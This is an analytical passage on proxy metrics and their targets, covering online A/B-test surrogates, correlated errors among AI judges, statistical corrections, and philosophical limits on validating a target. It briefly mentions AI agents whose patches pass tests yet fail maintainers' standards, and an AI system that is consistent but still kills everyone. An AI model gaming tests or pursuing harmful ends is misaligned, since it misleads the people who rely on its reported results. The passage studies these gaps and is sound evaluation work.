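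At the high end, *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.82 between proxy and target at Meta. The target was a product change's effect on unpaid bills, which takes at least 60 days to measure, and the proxy was a model's immediate prediction of that effect.

A treatment can improve the proxy but harm the target even when R² is high. If the fitted line is effect on target = −2 + 0.5 × effect on proxy, R² could be 1, but a treatment that raises the proxy by 3 would lower the target by 0.5. Researchers therefore need the intercept and slope as well as R². The comparison between trials also isn't randomised, so treatments with large proxy effects may differ in other ways that affect the target.

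### Predicting long-term value online

Online platforms run enough experiments to use this design on a large scale. In an A/B test, a platform randomly gives some users a new version of its product and others the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests typically last three days to three months, but the platforms care about longer-term results, such as how many people still use the service after six months.

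A surrogate index predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measurements. Suppose an index fitted to past data predicts a user's yearly spending as $0.20 per visit plus $3 per purchase in the first week. If a new version raises first-week visits by 0.5 per user and purchases by 0.1, the index estimates that yearly spending will rise by $0.40 per user.

When the platform learns the index by observing past users, the estimate depends on three main assumptions:

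- Nothing unmeasured affects both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome.
- The short-term measurements transmit the whole effect of the change, much as Prentice's criterion requires.
- The relation among past users also holds for users in the new experiment.

People with more free time may visit more now and stay longer, which would violate the first assumption. A permanent change to a product violates the second if it keeps affecting users after the test ends. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, methods using observational data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to learn an index from past experiments, but many platforms have too few long experiments to do this.

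A biased index can still support reasonable decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test arms at Netflix. Their index predicted an outcome's value at day 63 from data on its first 14 days. Statistical conclusions based on the index matched those based on the actual day-63 results about 95% of the time.

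That agreement rate can be misleading, because a high rate is easy to reach when most changes do nothing. If only 5% of changes had a detectable effect, an index that never detected one would also agree 95% of the time. For changes that the day-63 results would have justified launching, the index's recall in the study was 79% and 65%, so it missed between about a fifth and a third of them.

### How often the signs agree

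Sign agreement, the share of experiments in which the proxy and the target move in the same direction, is a simpler measure. If the proxy rose in 30 past experiments and the target also rose in 21 of them, agreement is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. A fuller count would include experiments in which the proxy fell.

The figure also needs a baseline. If the target rose in 70% of all the platform's experiments, whether or not the proxy rose, then a rise in the proxy provided no information about whether the target would rise. Sign agreement ignores the size of changes, so a proxy that correctly predicts many tiny gains and misses one large loss can look good.

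Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely reverse between the short and long run, but they identified exceptions, including changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including its rules against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

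Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on reversals. Platforms usually end a test early when its effect is very large, so the long experiments on record are not a random sample.

### Noise that both measurements share

Even when a change has no effect, chance will make the two groups in an experiment slightly different. If the group given the new version happens to have more enthusiastic users, its clicks and long-term spending will both be higher. Across many experiments, the estimated effects on clicks and spending will then be correlated, even though the changes affected neither.

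Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how large this distortion is. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For experiments that each split n users equally between two groups, the expected result is approximately

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

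Suppose clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases, so the true effects have a covariance of −1. Across users, clicks and purchases have a covariance of +500, because active people do more of both. With 1,000 users per experiment, noise adds 2 to the estimated covariance, making it +1, which has the wrong sign. With 10,000 users, noise adds 0.2 and the estimate is −0.8. Running more experiments of the same size would not help, because the same noise term appears in all of them.

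Researchers can estimate the covariance across users from the platform's records and subtract its contribution. At Netflix, this reduced the median bias by about 63% in experiments that Bibaut and colleagues had artificially shrunk. However, they measured bias against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so this was not an independent check.

Another remedy, which needs no subtraction, is to randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the target from the other. The halves contain different people, so their chance errors are independent, and the covariance between the two estimates across experiments reflects only the true effects. The estimates are noisier, however, because each half has fewer users.

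The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) weighs a proxy's true correlation with the target against its noise. If r is that correlation and q is the noise variance divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects, the correlation between the estimated proxy effect and the true target effect is r/√(1 + q). This is 0.45 for a proxy with r = 0.9 and q = 3, and 0.50 for one with r = 0.6 and q = 0.44. In an experiment ten times as large, q is a tenth as large, and the first proxy becomes the better choice, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.59 for the second.

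Removing shared noise makes the estimated relation more accurate on average, but it does not always help a platform choose between proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and a shared-noise covariance of 1.0. For proxy B, these values are 0.8 and 0.4. Before correction, the estimated covariances are therefore 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B. An exact correction reduces them to 1.0 and 0.8, which shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from having few experiments unchanged. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably would take 16 times as many experiments.

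Provenzano studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. Candidates that shared more noise with the target also tended to track it better when he measured the effects on separate halves of the customers. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs of candidates correctly. Two methods that removed all the shared noise ordered 73.0% and 64.3% correctly. A method that corrected only for noise in the proxy ordered 85.4% correctly.

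The result depends on the shared noise favouring the better proxies. When Provenzano set this noise to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind all but one of the corrections. In a clickbait case like the one above, the noise favours the worse proxies, so removing it should help. Tests on held-out real experiments ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the simulations, but no single difference between methods was statistically significant. A platform still has to remove the shared noise if it wants to know how much the target will move.

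### The proxymate checks

In July 2026, Darmon and colleagues at Meta released proxymate, a free software package with 46 checks on a proxy, grouped into four levels.

| Level | Question | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity (5 checks) | Do the cases with a measured target resemble the whole population? | Differences in average characteristics, and whether a few cases dominate after weighting |
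| Unit (27 checks) | Does the proxy match the target for individual users or items? | Average error, correlation, accuracy of predicted probabilities |
| Estimate (8 checks) | Does the proxy give the same overall answer within one experiment or dataset? | Sign agreement, and whether the proxy's confidence interval contains the target estimate |
| Domain (6 checks) | Does the relation hold across experiments or other settings? | R², slope, error when predicting an experiment left out of the fit |

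The unpaid bills case shows why one summary number isn't enough. It covered 27 test arms from 22 experiments, and Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality. For individual users, the predictions failed the checks on precision. Across arms, R² was 0.82, the slope was 0.98 and the signs agreed in 23 of the 27. But when the software predicted each arm from the others, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. Meta therefore used the proxy to judge an effect's sign but not its size. The R² may also be somewhat inflated, because weighting experiments by their precision does not remove noise that the proxy and target share.

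In another case, Meta wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging service were scams. Experts had labelled a sample from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were far more common than on the service as a whole. Scams made up 31.9% of the sample, but the estimate fell to 3.0% when Meta weighted the sample to resemble the whole service. With this weighting, the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected them all. The weighted estimate was unreliable, because the labelled accounts came from a narrow part of the population.

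When the labelled sample is representative, proxymate can correct a biased proxy using a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = proxy average for everyone + (target average − proxy average in the labelled sample)

If the proxy averages 14% overall, and in the labelled sample the proxy averages 12% and the target 9%, the corrected estimate is 14% minus the 3-point difference, or 11%. The correction adds noise, so it reduces the expected squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences between target and proxy, and n is the number of labelled cases. With σ = 10 and n = 100, the threshold is 1, so correcting a bias of 0.5 would increase the expected squared error.

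The software can also run its checks separately for different groups of people, which matters when an overall correlation hides a disparity, as it did with the hospital score that predicted cost. The checks test whether the proxy and target agree statistically, but do not establish why.

### When the intervention is new

A relation between a proxy and its target learned from past experiments can fail when a new intervention changes the proxy in a different way. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind, so an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to how a site ranks content. One participant described a platform that finds a link between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the old link fails, as in causal Goodhart.

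Past experiments can't reveal this failure. Suppose that in 50 tests of better recommendations, each extra visit in the first week was associated with half an extra visit per week six months later. The trial-level R² could be close to 1. If a reminder then adds one visit in the first week and none later, the line fitted to those tests wrongly predicts a lasting gain of half a visit per week, and their R² doesn't change. Very large effects can cause a similar problem even for a familiar kind of change, because the past tests may not include effects that large.

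Some participants thought broader measures could work across different kinds of experiment. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling the two views by asking how each change affects users. Evidence from one experiment is more relevant to another if the changes they test work through the same steps, such as helping people find what they want sooner.

Results from one group of people can also fail to apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's findings too widely. The trial enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack, so its results do not directly show what flecainide does in people with other heart conditions. Researchers have to measure the target again for those patients, as they do for users facing a new kind of product change. The workshop's participants thought that even a few long experiments were often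 worth running, because such experiments show how well an index predicts the outcome.

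## When the measurement of the target is itself unreliable

Measuring the target again helps only if the new measurement is reliable. Reviewers can disagree at random or all be too strict or too lenient, and the reference measure can have the same errors as the proxy. Each kind of error distorts the measured gap between proxy and target differently.

### How reference errors distort the gap

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 40 are right. The proxy, an AI judge, passes all 40 and also passes 20 wrong answers that sound confident, so the true level gap is 20 points. The table shows what a study would find with four reference measures.

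| Reference measure | Answers it passes | Measured gap | Agreement with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 40 | 20 points | 80% |
| Reverses 10% of its verdicts at random | 42 on average | 18 points | 74% |
| Rejects 10 right answers for being too short | 30 | 30 points | 70% |
| Passes the same 20 confident wrong answers | 60 | 0 points | 100% |

Random errors hardly change the gap here, because they partly cancel, but they make the proxy look less accurate than it is. Researchers can estimate these errors from how often reviewers disagree. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, for example, uses kappa to correct the apparent accuracy of medical tests that depend on experts' unreliable readings. Random errors can also change a close ranking. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators at first agreed on only 65% of the labels for one of three qualities. Excluding the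 adjudicated labels changed the ranking of four evaluation methods on that quality, so the study gives no definite ranking for it.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove a systematic error that they all share. Researchers can check for such an error by including outputs whose quality they already know. METR did this with human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and its maintainers approved only 68% of them.

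Shared error is the most dangerous kind because it makes a proxy look more accurate than it is. If two AI judges both overrate confident answers, their scores agree and the measured gap disappears. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical medical example. Of 100 people with typhoid, a reference test detects 50 and a new test detects 80, so the new test's true sensitivity is 80%. If the tests miss people independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 people the reference test detected, and its apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If they tend to miss the same people, the new test might detect 48 of the 50, for an apparent sensitivity of 96%.

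Shared error can also distort a comparison between two proxies. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. A study that uses an AI model as the reference may therefore favour the proxy that most resembles that model.

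### How often AI judges share errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

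For the ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The figure measures how much information the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote would be.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, two of these judges would both be wrong on about 5%, so a second judge would repeat more than half of the first one's mistakes.

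The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of models from the same company, which weakens the case for panels like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, though an earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found higher correlations within a company. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%.

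Some of the errors that judges appear to share may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better answer seems to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges, but wrong labels matter more for judges that rarely err.

Human labels can also share errors with an AI judge. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, annotators saw an earlier AI judge's assessment before giving their own, and they agreed with 80.6% of its labels. *Poli-Bias* acknowledges that seeing the assessment first inflates the annotators' agreement with similar judges.

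### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's passes consist of right answers that it recognises and wrong answers that it misses:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

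Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. If a judge passes 50% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the true rate is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 43%.

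The denominator measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. When it is close to zero, small errors in the other figures become very large errors in the result.

Researchers usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. With labels for 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on the 43% is about 7 percentage points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. Having people label 200 random answers, without using the judge, would give about the same margin. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the correction can beat using the labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

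The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same for the labelled answers and the answers whose pass rate is being corrected. System A, from the worked example at the start, had a sensitivity of 0.875 (70 of 80) and a specificity of 0.667 (80 of 120), and the formula correctly adjusts its pass rate from 55% to 40%. Applying the same error rates to system B's 60% gives 49%, but B's true rate was 35%. The correction therefore increases B's false lead over A from five points to nine.

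Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49).

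A judge's errors can also depend on the length of the run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of web agents' runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps could therefore look worse than it is, even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading.

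### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Meta's proxymate software uses to correct a proxy's average with a few reference labels. If the proxy averages 0.60 on 10,000 outputs, and the reference labels average 0.12 lower than the proxy on a random 200 of them, the corrected estimate is 0.48.

The 95% margin of error is

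1.96 × √(variance of the difference / number of labels + variance of the proxy / number of outputs)

Suppose the standard deviation of the difference is 0.45. If both measures are pass/fail, the proxy's variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.45²/200 + 0.24/10,000), or about 0.06. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so scoring more outputs with the proxy would barely reduce it.

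The proxy helps only a little in this example. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 0.069. Adding the 10,000 proxy scores reduces it to 0.063, about the same reduction as 40 extra labels would give. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by weighting the proxy according to how well it predicts the reference. With the best weight, about 0.6, the margin falls to 0.056, which is equivalent to adding about 100 labels.

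The method is valid however accurate the proxy is, but in its basic form it requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs under study. Suppose the labels come from a harder set of questions, on which 20% of answers are right. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 34% of these answers, 14 points above the reference. Subtracting 14 points from a pass rate of 50% on the easier questions gives 36%. The error-rate correction would still give 43%, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets.

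Both methods estimate what the reference measure would have shown if it had been applied to every output. If the reference, like the proxy, scores confident answers too highly, the correction does not remove that error.

### Selecting outputs by proxy score

Both methods fail when a developer chooses outputs by proxy score, because this favours outputs that the proxy overrates. Suppose a developer keeps only the 110 answers from system A that passed. The pass rate is now 100%, and the error-rate formula, using A's original sensitivity and specificity, gives an impossible estimate of 123% right answers. Subtracting A's original 15-point gap gives 85%. In fact, 70 of the 110 answers (64%) are right.

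Best-of-n sampling causes the same problem. In the normal model, labels from unselected outputs would show nothing to correct, no matter how large the gap is among the selected outputs.

Using the proxy to decide which outputs to review is also a mistake unless the analysis accounts for that selection. If reviewers checked only the answers that passed, they would find that 40 of 110 were wrong, a gap of 36 points between the proxy and the target. Subtracting this gap from system A's overall pass rate of 55% would give 19%, less than half the true rate of 40%.

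The remedy is to review a random sample of the outputs that remain after selection. Reviewers can still concentrate on doubtful outputs if every output has a known, nonzero chance of review. The analysis then gives more weight to outputs that were less likely to be reviewed, so the difference on an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. Ameur and colleagues compared random audits with reused error rates in simulations of four agents. Reusing the error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never recovered the correct ranking in 250 trials. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

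### Inference without trusted labels

Researchers can't learn the true share of right answers at all if they have no trusted labels and the judges' errors may depend on one another in any way. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this by considering judges whose verdicts follow the same pattern for right and wrong answers. Their votes would look the same whether 0% or 100% of the answers were right. Assuming that right answers get at least as many votes on average as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be the same.

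Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity narrow the range. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, then:

(observed rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ observed rate / a

If the observed rate is 50% and the minimum values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the true rate is between 37.5% and 55.6%. This range holds no matter how often the judges make the same errors, but a and b have to come from a source other than the judges' votes, normally labelled examples.

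Researchers can also estimate the true rate by making assumptions about the judges' errors. If three judges are each better than chance and err independently, their verdicts correlate only because all three respond to whether the answer is right. Researchers can then use the strength of the correlations to calculate each judge's accuracy, and from that the true rate. But a shared bias also creates correlations, which this method counts as accuracy. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the method estimated a true rate of 50.2% when it was actually 52.5%. Allowing for the judges' actual dependence widened the estimate to a range of 41% to 60%, and researchers can't determine that dependence from the same three judges' votes.

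In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) ask what imperfect checks can establish when trusted references are scarce. An AI model translates an informal argument into a formal language, and a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) tests the result. The proof assistant can't check whether the translation keeps the original meaning, so the researchers add other checks, such as whether the translation includes every claim in the source. The model revises its translation until it passes every check or runs out of attempts.

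Let w be the share of problems for which this process returns a wrong translation that passes, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Suppose an additional check would reject a fraction f of those correct translations and pass a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the model's sequence of attempts stays the same, then:

m × w ≤ new share of wrong passes ≤ w + c × f

With w = 10%, c = 70%, f = 5% and m = 40%, the new share is between 4% and 13.5%. An extra check can therefore make the result worse, because rejecting a correct translation leads to another attempt, which may be wrong and still pass.

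No labels are needed to show that a check that never rejects a correct translation can't increase the share of passing translations that are wrong. Syntax checks meet this condition, since a translation with a syntax error isn't correct. For the other checks, the bounds require error rates, which Xu and colleagues estimated from human annotations. The check that compared each statement with its source missed 73.3% of the errors on undergraduate mathematics but only 9.8% on competition problems, so error rates from one dataset may not apply to another. The theory therefore still requires some trusted judgements, though it reduces the need for a reference translation of every problem.

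### Poor measurement and poor choice of target

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses software for detecting inflammation around the root of a tooth. Studies often compare the software's findings with experts' readings of the same X-ray. Those readings are an adequate reference if the target is a visible shadow on the image, but not if the target is the disease, because the software and the experts both miss disease that the X-ray doesn't show. Adding more experts would make the readings more consistent but wouldn't fix this.

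Better data could make the measurement of the target more reliable. A three-dimensional scan provides evidence independent of the X-ray, although it detects only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm. With enough tissue samples, researchers could estimate the scan's errors and correct for them.

We can't use tissue samples to decide whether the software should look for every case of the disease or only cases that need treatment. If a clinic should look only for those that need treatment, even a perfect record of every case would measure the wrong target.

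## Why measuring divergence cannot show that the target is right

Better measurement can't tell a dental clinic which cases it ought to look for. The same limit applies to any study of divergence, because of what such a study measures:

1. Divergence is a relation between a proxy and a target.
2. To measure it, researchers first choose the target and then collect proxy scores and reference measurements.
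3. Their result therefore has the form "if this is the target, the proxy departs from it by this much".
4. That statement can be true whether or not anyone ought to pursue the target, so it can't show that they should.

### Two targets for the same patches

The target in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is whether a maintainer would merge the patch into the project's main code. A company that needs to stop a bug from crashing its own copy of the software might care only whether the patch fixes that bug.

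Suppose 100 patches pass the tests. Maintainers would merge 40 of them, reject 35 that work but are badly written, and reject 25 that don't work.

| Patches | Number | If the target is "would be merged" | If the target is "fixes the fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and would be merged | 40 | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Work but are badly written | 35 | False pass | Correct pass |
| Do not work | 25 | False pass | False pass |
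| Total false passes | | 60 | 25 |

The tests look poor when judged against one target and fairly good against the other, although the patches, test results and maintainers' comments are the same in both cases. Reviewing another 10,000 patches would make both totals more precise, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the targets.

Even "would be merged" can be defined in more than one way. Many projects expect every fix to come with tests, and if METR had held the agents to that rule, it would have counted far more of their patches as failures.

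The counts also don't show which of two measurements is the target. Swapping the proxy and the reference measure in the worked example of system A would turn the 40 false passes into false fails and the 10 false fails into false passes, and would change the level gap from 15 points to −15. People are usually right to trust expert review over a quick test, but they base that trust on what they know about reviewers and tests, and on what they want the software to do.

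### Testing the target against a further standard

Researchers could also check the target by following merged and rejected patches for two years and recording how much work it took to maintain the code. If the merged patches were no easier to maintain than the rejected ones, that would be a good reason to doubt the maintainers' standards.

In that study, however, the maintainers' verdict is the proxy and ease of maintenance is the target. The result depends on that choice of target, and ease of maintenance may not be worth pursuing in a prototype that its owners will discard next month. A further study could test ease of maintenance against the project's total cost or its usefulness to users, but the same question would then apply to the new target.

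Psychologists who study hiring have long dealt with a version of this, which they call the criterion problem. An employer usually validates a hiring test by correlating applicants' scores with a criterion, a later measure of their work such as supervisors' ratings. But supervisors may give high ratings to people they like or overlook work they don't see, so the criterion needs validating too.

Robert Thorndike, an American psychologist who had worked on selecting aircrew during the Second World War, set out the problem in *Personnel Selection* (1949). He distinguished immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria. For a pilot, the immediate criterion might be grades in flying school, and an intermediate one might be an instructor's rating at the end of advanced training. The ultimate criterion is the complete final goal of selecting or training someone, which for a military pilot would include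 everything that contributes to success in combat. It is nearly always complex and hardly ever available, so psychologists have to judge how relevant the available criteria are to it.

That judgement carries a lot of weight, because correlations don't pass reliably along the chain. Suppose a hiring test has a correlation of 0.5 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the ultimate criterion. The test's own correlation with the ultimate criterion must lie within

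0.5 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²))

which is anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99. The test could be an excellent guide to the final goal or a harmful one.

Thorndike called the last criterion ultimate because no higher standard exists for judging the outcome. It therefore can't be validated as the others can, by correlating it with a higher criterion. An air force can measure how well its pilots fight, but it has to decide whether to select them for winning battles or for bringing their crews home.

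Measuring divergence is still useful despite this regress. An employer that already wants low staff turnover can learn a great deal from finding that its supervisors' ratings don't predict turnover, without first proving that low turnover is good. Each step settles something for people who accept the next standard, but no number of steps can settle the matter for someone who rejects the last one.

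### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume described a more general gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage published in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality would state what is and is not the case, and then begin to state what ought and ought not to be, without explaining the step. He is usually read as arguing that a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only describe what is.

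Here is how the gap appears in an argument about patches:

- Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests.
- Therefore, developers ought to train their systems to satisfy maintainers.

The conclusion needs another premise, such as "AI systems ought to write code that maintainers would accept". Most readers supply it without noticing, so the argument sounds complete. A developer who builds throwaway prototypes could accept the first line and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves.

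Some philosophers think that facts alone can sometimes establish what ought to be done. John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that if Jones says, in ordinary circumstances, "I promise to pay you five dollars", then Jones has promised, has placed himself under an obligation, and so ought to pay. Targets often come from promises. If a contractor has promised a client patches that the project will merge, that promise is a fact, and it seems to make "would be merged" the right target for the job. Critics reply that Searle's argument relies on a premise hidden in the rules of promising, that people ought to keep their promises.

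Divergence studies can't show that the target is right, even if some facts do imply an "ought". Those would be facts about promises, needs or harms, and a table of test results and reviewers' verdicts doesn't contain them.

### Facts that count against a target

Evidence still has some bearing on targets. People often abandon targets because of evidence, and this can happen in at least four ways.

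A target may be impossible to reach. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it does what its specification requires, so nobody can be obliged to build a checker that always decides this. This impossibility comes close to showing from facts alone that the target is wrong, but the conclusion still relies on the principle that people are only obliged to do what they can. The choice of a new target also remains open, since one team might want a checker that almost never passes a wrong program, while another might want one that almost never rejects a right one.

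A target may rest on a false belief. The hospital whose risk score predicted cost assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care. A randomised trial could show that moderately ill patients benefit more. The hospital would then have a strong reason to stop selecting the sickest, but only because it already valued benefit. The trial would be another proxy assessment, with illness as the proxy and benefit as the target. A hospital that thought the sickest patients had the strongest claim to help, even if they gained less from it, could accept the trial's results and still select the sickest.

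A target may conflict with other aims. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) gives the example of automated hiring, where an employer may want a system to identify suitable candidates accurately and also select people from different groups at equal rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable in the first and 30 in the second. A perfectly accurate system would select 50 from the first and 30 from the second. A system that selects 40 from each must reject at least 10 suitable people from the first group and accept at least 10 unsuitable people from the second, so it is wrong about at least 20 of the 200. This proves that the employer can't have both perfect accuracy and equal rates, but not which to give up, or whether the count of "suitable" applicants was fair to begin with.

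Removing every conflict wouldn't be enough either. Decision theory has axioms for consistent preferences. One is that someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Anyone who obeys the axioms behaves as if maximising some measure of value. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the axioms don't restrict what that measure is, so an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill everyone.

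Finally, the people a target affects may reject it. A survey can show that patients object to a clinic judging its doctors by the length of appointments. How much their objection should count depends on whether they are entitled to a say, and whether the objection outweighs the interests of patients still waiting to be seen. In most clinics, few people would dispute that patients are entitled to a say, so it is easy to forget that this is a premise.

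### Dewey and the revision of ends

The American philosopher John Dewey would have objected to the search for a final value premise. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people form and revise their ends while pursuing them, as they learn what the means require them to give up and what else the results bring about.

Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat and like it, and people then start building houses and burning them down to get more. Dewey observed that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, this would not be absurd, because the villagers want roast pork and get it. It looks absurd only when they consider the houses they destroy to get it.

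A close match between method and target doesn't show that the target is worth what is lost in meeting it. To judge that, a study would also have to record the losses, and most divergence studies don't. They report how often a system's patches would be merged, for instance, but not how many hours the maintainers spent reviewing them. Maintainers who knew how long the reviews took might settle for a less demanding standard on minor fixes.

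Dewey's account is a good answer to the regress. People can improve on their current criterion without first finding an ultimate one, just as scientists can correct a mistake without certain foundations. The account is less successful at deriving a target from facts. The villagers stop burning houses because they value having somewhere to live, and the project relaxes its standard because it values its maintainers' time. Each revision relies on some value that stays fixed while the other changes. That value need not be ultimate, and the project may revise it next year, but the project could not have decided what to do from figures on maintainers' time alone.

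Gasser and colleagues recommend something similar for the oversight of AI, using a distinction from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, an organisation replaces a benchmark that has stopped working with a better one. In double-loop learning, it also questions the assumptions that made the old benchmark seem adequate.

They suggest watching for a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best systems, benchmark gains without gains in real use, and test questions leaking into training data. These are all reasons to doubt that a metric still tracks its target, but an organisation could act on every one without asking whether the target was worth having. They do question the target in their hypothetical example of a platform that optimises for user engagement. There, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly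 to ask who is being harmed, what would count as failure, and who has standing to raise the question, rather than whether engagement has risen. Evidence can help answer the first question once the group has agreed on what harm is, but the other two are largely for the group to decide.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has revised a proxy or a target. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence and sceptics respond by setting a harder one, their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks the sceptics are often reasonable, because a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence, and a system that passes without being generally intelligent reveals what the benchmark left out. This defence works if the sceptics meant the same thing by "intelligence" before and after. If seeing the result changed what they meant, they have a new target, and the old benchmark may have been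 a good proxy for the old target. The only reliable way to tell is for them to write down what they mean before the test.

### Whether validity includes values

Test theorists have argued for decades about whether questions of this kind belong to validation. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the most influential argument that they do. In *Validity* (1989), he treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take. He argued that someone validating a test should ask whether the scores mean what people say they mean, whether they are useful for the purpose, what values the interpretation carries, and what happens when people use the test.

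Messick thought that a bad consequence counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the attribute or picking up something irrelevant to it. If a mathematics test has wordy questions and poor readers lose university places as a result, the harm is evidence that the test partly measures reading.

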